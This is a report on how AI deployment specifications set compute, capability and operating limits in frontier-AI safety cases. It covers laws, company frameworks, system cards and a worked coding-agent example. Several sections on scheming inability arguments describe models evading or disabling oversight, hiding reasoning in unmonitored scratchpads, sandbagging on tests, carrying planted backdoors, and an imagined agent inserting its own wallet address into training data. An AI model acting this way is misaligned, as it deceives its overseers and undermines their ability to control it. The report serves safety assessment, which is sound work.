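# How AI deployment specifications state compute and capability limits for safety cases

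## What a safety case is and where its limits are written down

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers have written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades. More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to adapt them to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capabilities. A developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator then makes the decision.

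An AI system's safety depends on its setting as much as on the system itself. An argument that a model is safe behind a monitored interface, with no network connection and an hour to work, may not hold for the same model with a payment card and a week. Someone therefore has to write down how much computation the model may use, how capable it is, and under what conditions it runs. This report calls any text that does this a "deployment specification". No standard document has that title, so reviewers often have to start by finding the text.

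*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how industries adopted safety cases after accidents. The British nuclear industry did so in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after King's Cross and Clapham, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to argue that the plant meets it. This replaced prescribed design rules, which could fall behind the technology. There is little evidence that the method makes anything safer. The paper concedes that industries adopted it mostly because it looks sensible, and that it can decay into paperwork. The review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod lost in 2006 highlighted that danger. The paper also quotes the British defence standard on safety cases,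 which requires a system to be acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment".

Suppose a company wants a coding model to work on its internal software. In the planned setting, D, the model can edit one code repository and has no internet connection, each session ends after two hours, and an engineer reads every change before it goes live. The safety case's conclusion is that the model is safe enough in D. Six months later, a manager connects the model to the internet. Every test in the safety case may still be sound, but the case covers only D, and the model no longer runs in D. Whoever changes the setting needs a new argument, or at least has to show that the old one still holds.

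### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough", and the arguments are the reasons for believing the system meets them. The evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds.

- Claim: in setting D, the model cannot send the company's source code to an outside server.
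- Argument: sending the code would take a network route out of the machine, and D contains none.
- Evidence: an engineer tried forty ways of reaching an outside address from the model's machine, and all of them failed.
- Defeater: the machine can reach an internal server for software packages, and that server forwards requests to the internet.

A defeater is a possible fact that, if true, would undermine a claim or its evidence. If this one is true, the forty test results are still valid, but the claim no longer follows from them. The company can answer it by adding a limit (no access to the package server) or by providing evidence that the server forwards nothing. Buhl and colleagues note that developers rarely prove a claim outright. Evidence gives some reason to believe it, which a defeater can override.

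The word "argument" has different meanings in the two common notations. In Claims Arguments Evidence, an argument is the justification that ties one claim to one piece of evidence, as in the second line above. In Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language that Habli and colleagues use, the argument is the whole hierarchy of claims that leads up to the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues follow the Goal Structuring usage. In either notation, a reviewer has to check whether the lower claims imply the top one and whether the evidence supports the lower claims.

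### Compute, capability and operating conditions

The bounds on a deployment fall into three kinds, and the first is compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses while it works. People often measure it in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), hours or money. The developer fixes training compute before release, but anyone who modifies the model later can add to it. Inference compute can change with every task, because the same model can be given anywhere from a minute to a week and from one attempt to a thousand.

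Capability limits describe what the model can do and how well. A company can directly cap inference compute or cut a network connection, but it cannot directly set a capability. It has to test the model and then claim that its ability stays below some level, so a capability limit is partly an empirical finding, which can be wrong. Operating conditions are everything else about the setting: users, tools, network access, human oversight, run time, and number of copies.

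Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that contains all three. Their hypothetical model has a trillion parameters and was trained with 10^26 FLOP of compute. Anyone with a free account can use it online, and a second AI system flags suspected misuse to staff. "Unacceptable risk" means a chance of 10^-7 or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The safety case rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability red lines. The scope also includes a buffer for improvement after release, and the developer must write a new safety case once improvements exceed it.

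The sketch is offered only as an illustration, with no claim that it would be sound. Its buffer covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model), plus "additional training using over 10% of pre-training compute". That wording sets a minimum but no maximum. Presumably the intended limit is up to 10%, which here would be 10^25 FLOP. The sketched scope also doesn't cap inference compute, so it treats users with large and small budgets as the same setting.

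### The documents in which the limits appear

Few of the documents that AI developers publish or file are full safety cases. Most contain only some of the parts, such as thresholds with no argument for them or test results with no stated conclusion.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy for all its frontier models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Their readers are the public, the company's own decision-makers and, increasingly, regulators. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.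 The framework therefore has to address capability limits, but the statute leaves the level of each threshold to the company.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a representative example. It is both the company's framework for SB 53 and the public summary of its framework for European purposes. It sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattack, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation. The top cyber tier concerns a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. The term "tool-augmented" makes an operating condition part of the capability threshold, so testing the model without tools would not settle whether it had reached the tier. OpenAI also keeps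 its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A reader who wants the company's capability limits therefore has to compare two policies before turning to documents about a particular model.

A framework applies to a whole company, while a safety case applies to one system. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer would have to show that it followed the framework and also justify the framework itself, by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

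The public document about a particular model is usually the system card, a long account of the model's tests and safeguards that the developer releases with it. In California, the system card can also serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires of anyone who deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. That report must state the intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses", which are broad operating conditions. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of material removed and explain why, and they must keep the full text for five years. The law does not require the report to state an amount of compute, even though it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning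 and reinforcement learning. That threshold determines who must report and does not limit how the model may run.

System cards are worth reading closely even where they look settled. One card from Anthropic (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, so a conclusion about one does not automatically apply to the other. In June 2026 the company corrected the card's executive summary, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the body of the card gave it as "very low".

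Risk reports come closest to safety cases in form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has a chapter on their scope, contents, publication, redaction and external review. Their readers include the public and outside reviewers. Since April, according to Anthropic's change log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in the company's governance, can also request an external review. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 opens by concluding that the model does not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to later catastrophe. The report covers harm that arises largely from the model's own actions, but not deliberate misuse by people. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, goes through a threat model, the relevant models and a series of numbered claims.

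A risk report's scope can also include a cutoff date. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers models as of July 15, before the release of Claude Opus 5. The report's conclusions do not automatically apply to that release. The most capable model it covers is "Model 2", which existed only inside the company and which Anthropic has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The deployment context for that model is Anthropic's own offices and computers, so a limit on public access would not strengthen its safety case.

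An argument can have the form of a safety case and still have weak support. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined one part of the February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In that part, Anthropic argues that the risk from automated research is very low because Opus 4.6 cannot easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers at the company. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic based its claim about these jobs mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One obvious possible defeater is that the 16 knew the model only with the tools and inference compute they happened to have.

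In Europe the equivalent document is the Model Report, written mainly for the European Commission's AI Office. The duty to produce one comes from a code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. It notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the Californian figure.

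Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the chapter set out what the Model Report must contain (the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text). Under Measure 7.1, the company must describe the model's capabilities and affordances (what the deployment lets the model do or use, such as tools), the versions in circulation, and their expected uses. It must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 covers test results, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, assumptions about how others will build the model into their products, and the safeguards with their known weaknesses. Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside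 evaluators and security reviewers. Under Measure 7.5, the company must report whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape, for instance through a much more efficient architecture.

The items in Measures 7.1 to 7.5 make up most of a safety case, and a conscientious company could file one, but none of them names a ceiling on inference compute. The drafters knew that inference compute matters. One of the chapter's recitals tells companies to consider the computing resources available to the model at inference time, and under Measure 7.6 an increase in inference compute may be a reason to update the report. A company is unlikely to notice that it has passed a ceiling it never wrote down, so a careful writer will include one even though the measures don't ask for it.

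The public may never see that number, because Measure 7.7 lets companies send their reports to the AI Office through a secure channel. Those reports must be unredacted except where national security law forbids it. OpenAI treats the Model Report and the Californian transparency report as the same document, although their required contents differ greatly. For one of its models, the capability tiers are in the framework, the justification is in the Model Report, and many of the test details are in the system card. Under SB 53, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. By contrast, British defence practice puts the operating envelope and any limitations on use together in a section of the safety case report for the operator.

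## Work out which limits the argument needs

A deployment specification could record hundreds of facts about a system, and most of them have no bearing on whether it is safe. To find the ones that do, start from the argument and work downwards:

1. Write the top claim in full, including the harm, the setting and the period it covers.
2. Break it into subclaims until each one is specific enough to test.
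3. For each subclaim, ask which quantity would make it false if someone raised it.
4. Give that quantity a limit, no higher than the evidence reaches.

The specification needs limits only on quantities that could make a subclaim false if they changed, and it can simply describe everything else. For example, a larger token budget could falsify the subclaim that a coding agent cannot finish a working attack within one task, so the budget needs a maximum. A change in the programming language of the company's software probably couldn't, so a description is enough. A few quantities need a minimum instead. The subclaim that engineers will catch bad code fails when they have less time for each change, so the specification needs to set a minimum time per change.

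### The top claim and the type of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar order of work. The developer first describes the whole system and where it will run. It then replaces "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's servers. Next it justifies its assumptions about the setting. Finally, it assesses how the AI systems behave, first in small groups and then in combination. The claim covers a fixed "deployment window", and extending that window requires a reassessment.

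By contrast, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a sample claim, not limited to any setting, that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". To defend that claim, a company would have to show that no possible tool, budget or round of extra training could enable the system to cause serious harm.

How much the claim has to cover depends on the type of argument. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types, which they explain with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security company vouches that it is safe (deference).

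A strict inability argument has to hold even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, so a company that makes one can't rely on a token cap or a missing network connection. It needs limits on the model's capability and on how far anyone could improve the model during the deployment window. A control argument can rely on restrictions, and each one becomes a limit that someone has to enforce. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that control and inability arguments both require capability below some threshold, so an argument that rests on oversight also needs a limit on what the overseen system can do. For a trustworthiness argument, the main worry is that deployment differs from testing, for instance because users try harder than the testers did to make the model misbehave. A deference argument depends instead on the reliability of an AI adviser.

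Authors sometimes use "inability" in a looser sense. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) allow an inability argument that covers only one setting. Their example is a superhumanly persuasive model that can't persuade anyone because it is used only as a classifier, with no room to write out its reasoning. This use of the word seems reasonable, but the argument depends on the model staying a classifier, so the specification has to include that condition.

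### What the cyber template assumes

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks that a developer could fill in for a real model. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has yet seen, so the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. The developer cannot withdraw the model once outsiders can download the weights, so a safety case that relies on withdrawal must include a limit on who holds them.

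For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The template works through one in which a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. An appendix compares this person to a data analyst, with up to $1,000, several weeks and access to commercial AI models. The model provides "uplift" if it raises this person to a higher tier. The next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience and the same budget, so the two tiers differ mainly in skill.

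The attacker's $1,000 is therefore a compute limit, but one that varies with the price of tokens. If the price halves, the attacker can buy twice as many. A developer who fills in the template should convert the sum into tokens and record the price used.

Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, because a model that can't help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere. This reasoning works better for differences in attackers' skill than for differences in their funding. Their list of attackers includes nation states that spend $1–10 million on an operation and build specialised software around the model. Such a state might get help from a model that is useless to a data analyst. The template partly allows for this by requiring more thorough elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) when the attacker is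 more sophisticated. A developer that tests only for novice attackers should limit who can access the model or explain why better-funded attackers don't matter.

The developer next turns each risk model into proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the real attack. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a string of text hidden in a target system. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass marks, the developer needs to measure how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. If the apprentices tested are unusually good, the pass mark will be too high, and a model could stay below it while giving real attackers substantial help.

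An attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model, so the testers have to decide which tools to give the model. The template says that the proxy tasks should predict what the model can do in a "realistic setting". The appendix defines this as the typical prompts, fine-tuning, scaffolding, compute budget and internet access with which people may use the model, but gives no values for them. The template doesn't set a test budget either. Under the most demanding standard of elicitation, testers keep improving the prompts and tools until further effort brings diminishing returns.

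That is reasonable for a template, but a finished safety case needs the numbers. If tokens cost $2 per million, $1,000 buys 500 million. A test that stopped at one million tokens would cover a small fraction of what the attacker could afford, and models often solve more tasks with larger budgets. The tests also rest on the assumption that attackers have no better training data than the testers, although a state may hold a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds as a partial answer. Clymer and colleagues similarly want a safety margin, which a developer could measure by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and seeing how difficult a version it can complete.

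### What a scheming inability argument assumes

Balesni and colleagues define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developer did not intend. In their scheming inability argument, the model cannot reason its way to such a strategy. Even with a goal and a strong incentive, it would either fail to recognize that someone with opposing goals oversees it, or recognize this but be unable to act on it by playing along for the time being, evading or disabling the oversight, or trying to change the overseer's goals.

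The argument needs a limit on the model's ability to reason in this way, but that ability also depends on the setting. The paper distinguishes reasoning that a monitor can easily see in the model's output, reasoning that the model disguises there, and reasoning that leaves no visible trace. A model that needs to write out its plans may be easy to catch while someone reads them, but it can scheme unseen if a manager gives it an unmonitored scratchpad. Alongside the capability limit, the specification should therefore state whether the model has a scratchpad and whether anyone reads it.

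The argument also assumes that the tests cover all the relevant capabilities and resemble real use closely enough to predict it. The tests must draw out nearly everything the model can do, which requires evidence that it did not underperform on purpose. Finally, the argument assumes that a model that cannot scheme is very unlikely to cause this kind of harm. That could be false if someone has secretly trained the model to insert flaws into code, since it would then carry out a plan it could not have devised. Security around the training data can support this assumption, so the limits should cover who may modify the model.

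Balesni and colleagues try the argument on an imaginary agent inside an AI company, and the argument fails. The agent can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours, and it prepares datasets for training other models. It does well on most tests of visible scheming reasoning, and people won't always be watching its reasoning in deployment. Balesni and colleagues then try to argue that the agent couldn't cause harm even if it schemed. This fails too, because when testers in a simulation tell the agent to slip the address of its own cryptocurrency wallet into a dataset, it succeeds about half the time. Both arguments need a capability limit below what the agent can already do. Rewording the limit wouldn't help, so the company has to choose a weaker agent or a different argument.

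Google DeepMind published a scheming inability case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that severe harm would require the model to have both awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind then used tests to support the claim that the model lacks at least one of the two. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found over three months of part-time work. They credit DeepMind with an unusually explicit argument but dispute that severe harm requires such stealth. A faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 involved no concealment, yet it sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

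Bad code can do enormous damage by accident, without sabotage, if it reaches a privileged system and the ordinary checks fail. A writer who limits only the model's capacity for stealth would leave out what the model may change and who has to approve the change.

### A coding agent as a worked example

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to fix bugs and add features in its own software. Its draft specification allows the agent 20 million tokens per task and up to 50 copies in parallel, with no live internet access. The company ran its capability tests with the same token limit. This example assumes the model is weak enough for an inability argument, which may not be true of the strongest models.

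The top claim is that, for the next six months and in this setting, neither the agent nor any employee using it can produce a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in widely used server software. The company tested one copy of the agent on 60 problems of this kind, and it solved none. Following the four steps gives this table:

| Claim | Limit | Evidence | What breaks if the company exceeds the limit |
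|---|---|---|---|
| One copy cannot produce the attack within one task | 20 million tokens per task | No successes on 60 test problems at 20 million tokens each | The results don't cover the larger budget, and the agent may succeed with it |
| Many copies cannot produce it, together or by repeated tries | 50 copies in parallel | None yet, because the tests used one copy at a time | The agents have more combined compute and more chances to succeed |
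| The agent cannot look up the parts it is missing | No live internet access | Engineers tried to reach outside addresses from the agent's machine and failed; the tests also ran offline | The agent can find published attack code or call another model, so the offline tests understate its ability |
| The agent in use is no more capable than the one tested | Same model version, tools and scaffolding as in the tests | Matching records of the tested and deployed versions | The test results describe a different system |

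The draft specification didn't contain the last limit. The company needs it because the other rows assume that the deployed agent is the one that was tested.

The row about many copies shows a more serious gap. Fifty copies at 20 million tokens each can use a billion tokens between them, and nobody has tested the agent at anything near that. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of the work changes as the number of cooperating copies grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The company could also add a new limit that prevents its copies from communicating.

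Even with isolation, an attempt could succeed by luck. If the 60 problems are a fair sample, no successes is compatible with a success rate as high as about 5% per attempt, at 95% confidence. For *n* independent attempts with success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 50, this is about 92%. To keep that chance below 1%, the company would need a success rate under 0.02% per attempt, and showing that would take roughly 15,000 failures in a row.

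Clymer and colleagues give the same formula but warn against relying on it, partly because a developer that notices a failed attempt will respond before the next one. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent, and the true figure could be well under 92%. But 50 copies working for six months will make far more than 50 attempts if people keep asking, and the draft doesn't limit the total number of attempts.

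Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through a related scenario. A fictional robotics company wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people, and considers using DeepMind's scheming safety case as part of its own. They raise several challenges about timing, including that the agent may become more capable within the period the claim covers, and that its code may already be in products the company has shipped. Shutting down the agent would not affect that code. They also note that frontier developers do not currently give customers such safety cases to build on. A customer may therefore have to work out the model's limits from public documents or test for them itself.

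### Two common mistakes

A limit should apply to the quantity the argument depends on, even if something else is easier to count. The claim about the coding agent depends on how much compute goes into one attack, but the company caps tokens per task, perhaps because its billing system already records them that way. An attack can spread over several tasks, since the agent could save its notes in the code repository at the end of one task and read them in the next. After ten tasks, it could have used 200 million tokens on the attack without exceeding the cap. The company can cap the total across linked tasks or stop the agent from carrying work over. If it does neither, it should test the agent at the larger total.

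The other mistake is to leave an assumption in the evidence without stating it as a limit in the specification. Suppose the testers gave the agent a command line and a text editor, and this choice of tools appears only in the methods section of the test report. The deployed version also has a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random input until something crashes. If the specification contains only the three limits from the draft, the deployment stays within all of them. But fuzzers are good at finding flaws, so the test results no longer support the claim.

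*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives several examples of unclear terms. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolding, memory and tools. The case covers "internal deployment" without explaining which teams would use the model, or whether the term extends to the rest of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. In fairness to DeepMind, the reviewers were unsure whether the company had used the case to make a deployment decision or had published it only as research.

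Someone who reads the test report alongside the specification will find most of these omissions. Every setting the testers fixed may need a limit, including the tools, the number of attempts, the time allowed, the prompts and the model version. For each one, the writer can ask whether the deployment will stay within what the testers used and, if not, whether the claim still holds.

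## State the compute limits

The coding agent's draft specification allows 20 million tokens per task. Two engineers could apply that limit in ways that differ a hundredfold if one counts only the text the agent writes and the other also counts everything it reads. A specification could also state the limit in training FLOP, effective compute, parallel copies, running time, money or hardware, and a limit that looks strict in one of these units can be very loose in another.

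### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as their measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts. It stays the same however people use the finished model, so it can't be used to tell a deployment in which the model works for a minute from one in which it works for a week.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and allows the Commission to amend it through secondary legislation. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act still listed 10^25 in September 2026, after that summer's amendments.

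California's threshold of 10^26 operations is also open to revision. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition that sets the threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to send its recommendations to the Legislature. The department took public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. In August 2026, the National Law Review still gave the threshold as 10^26.

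The two laws count slightly different computation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes a recital of the EU Act that includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 53 also includes later fine-tuning but doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training and another 2 × 10^25 on generating the training data. Its total under the EU Act is 1.1 × 10^26, but under SB 53 it could argue for a total of 9 × 10^25, just below California's threshold.

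Training compute is harder to count for models derived from other models. A developer might distil a large model (train a smaller one to imitate it) or quantize it (store its parameters less precisely). European Commission guidelines from July 2025 require the developer to include the compute used for the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Lawfare points out that SB 53 leaves open whether the original compute counts when one company fine-tunes another's model. Counting it might make Airbnb a frontier developer for fine-tuning the Qwen model it uses for customer service, while excluding it could let companies that adapt open models deploy near-frontier systems with little oversight. A specification that gives a training-compute figure should therefore state whether it includes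 compute used for earlier models and which activities it counts.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) why compute thresholds can't measure danger. More training compute has so far tended to mean more capability, so compute is a usable proxy for capability. But better algorithms allow developers to build high-risk systems with less compute, so a threshold can miss a small, capable model and flag many large, harmless ones for evaluation. The Forum concludes that compute thresholds are "at best used as an initial filter". Developers therefore can't argue in a safety case that a model is safe just because its training stayed under 10^25 FLOP.

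The coding agent's specification uses training compute more narrowly, to help identify the tested model. It should set the limit on additional training at zero.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to account for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same test scores with half the computation, a run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method counts as 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the old one. The developer can then compare models trained in different years. However, the adjustment depends on which tests are used, because a method might halve the compute needed for mathematics but barely help with biology. Outsiders also usually can't check the developer's figure.

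Anthropic formerly used effective compute to decide when to test a model again. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment if its results on risk-relevant tests amounted to a fourfold increase in effective compute. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work also triggered an assessment. Neither condition limited what the company could run.

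Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the fourfold figure is best treated as historical. Most company frameworks rely on capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's tiers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists such thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks.

A trigger based on effective training compute would also not be set off by the change that matters most for the coding agent, an increase in its token budget. If the company raised that budget from 20 million to a billion tokens, the model's effective training compute would stay the same.

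### Which tokens count

A token cap limits how much work a model can do on a problem, and providers already count tokens for billing. The hard part is deciding which tokens count toward the cap.

At each step of an agent's work, its software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model writes the next message or command. Suppose the model reads 99,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step. A cap of 20 million tokens then allows 200 steps if it covers both reading and writing, but 20,000 steps if it covers only writing.

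Much of the model's input at each step is text it has already processed. Providers can cache the earlier calculations, which avoids most of the repeated work. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study that gave four agent systems 100 million tokens per task, includes cached input in its token count. Its reasoning is that a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so over a long session the count with cached input grows in proportion to the count without it. On a logarithmic axis, switching between the two counts only moves the curve sideways. This doesn't affect comparisons of the curves' shapes, but when a specification sets a token limit, whether cached input counts towards it changes how long the agent may work.

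The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar definition. Its paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens, but not those used by a separate model that grades the answers. However, the paper gives the usual budget for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, as 64,000 total tokens in one place and 64,000 output tokens in another. A reviewer should check that the specification and the test report count tokens the same way, since otherwise a 20-million-token test doesn't support a 20-million-token cap.

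To compare inference with training, a writer can convert tokens to FLOP. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, and many large models use only some of their parameters each time. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 4 × 10^18 FLOP for 20 million tokens.

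The conversion is approximate. It leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer, and it overstates the total when the token count includes cached input. Many developers also keep the number of active parameters secret, so outsiders have to guess it. Still, the result is accurate enough to show that a training threshold has little relevance to inference. Even a billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP on this model, or 0.002% of the European threshold.

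### Copies, running time, money and hardware

A limit of 50 copies restricts how much work can happen at once. It needs a definition of "copy", because some agents can delegate work to subagents. If each of the 50 copies starts five subagents, 300 instances of the model are running.

A limit on running time is easy to enforce and useful when the safety case depends on a person noticing trouble before it spreads. But a faster server fits more work into each hour. McFadyen and colleagues had to convert other researchers' time and turn limits into tokens. They checked how many tokens their own models had used by the point where each limit would have stopped them. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems, 250 turns came to about 16 million. Different models or machines would give different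 figures.

Dollar budgets suit limits on attackers, such as the cyber template's $1,000, but work poorly as limits on a model because token prices differ so much between models. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's estimates for a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $300 buys about 350 million tokens of Opus or 25 billion of DeepSeek. The extra tokens may not make up for a weaker model, but a specification that gives only the dollar figure permits either amount.

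The type of token also affects the cost. Crosley revisits an estimate of $12,500 for a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Mythos Preview. The estimate priced every token at the output rate of $125 per million, but input tokens, which make up most of what agents use, cost $25 per million.

Even experienced researchers can set spending limits incorrectly. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures associated with Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model $300 and 72 hours per conjecture and stopped it when either ran out. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so they calculated its spending at an older model's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so the attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545–572.

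Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and removed one solution that had cost $405. They couldn't fully undo the mistake, because the agent had planned its work around a budget display that still showed about $140 left when it had spent $300. Astra's unsuccessful attempts all ran out of money before reaching the time limit.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, has better wording for a cost limit. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud compute when training began. A deployment specification could similarly name a price list and a date.

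SB 1047 also shows how to define a hardware limit. It described a computing cluster as machines with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days, though real clusters run below their theoretical maximum. For inference, a hardware limit covers every copy and task at once. Servers that can process 10,000 tokens a second can't process more than 864 million a day, however the agent divides up its work. But engineers keep finding ways to get more tokens from the same chips, so the company would have to measure the rate again after each software update.

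The table converts the coding agent's budget into some of these units. The time row uses the TerminalBench rate of about 2.2 million tokens an hour, and the cost rows use the AISI prices that Crosley quotes.

| | One task (20 million tokens) | Fifty tasks (1 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP, with 100 billion active parameters and no caching | 4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Running time for a single copy | 9 hours | 19 days |
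| Cost with Claude Opus 4.6 | $17 | $850 |
| Cost with DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.24 | $12 |

### Larger budgets make models more capable

The units used to state a compute limit matter because the strongest models now do better with a large compute budget than with a small one. Until recently, it was often fair to assume that the size of the budget made little difference.

In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, disproving one for $218 in 15 hours and proving another for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's set-up, and the total rose to five. The cheapest solutions to the three additional conjectures cost $363, $405 and $617. A safety case that cited the official run, with its $300 budget, as evidence that Astra couldn't solve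 those three would have been wrong at two or three times that budget.

Extra spending often achieved nothing, however. Astra failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, so the average cost per conjecture solved rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. Adamczewski and Bloom warn against treating the extra attempts as a benchmark score. Budget, set-up and number of attempts all varied, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra spending. Luck also mattered, since Astra solved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts.

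Failure in these runs was also only weak evidence that the problems were out of reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI.

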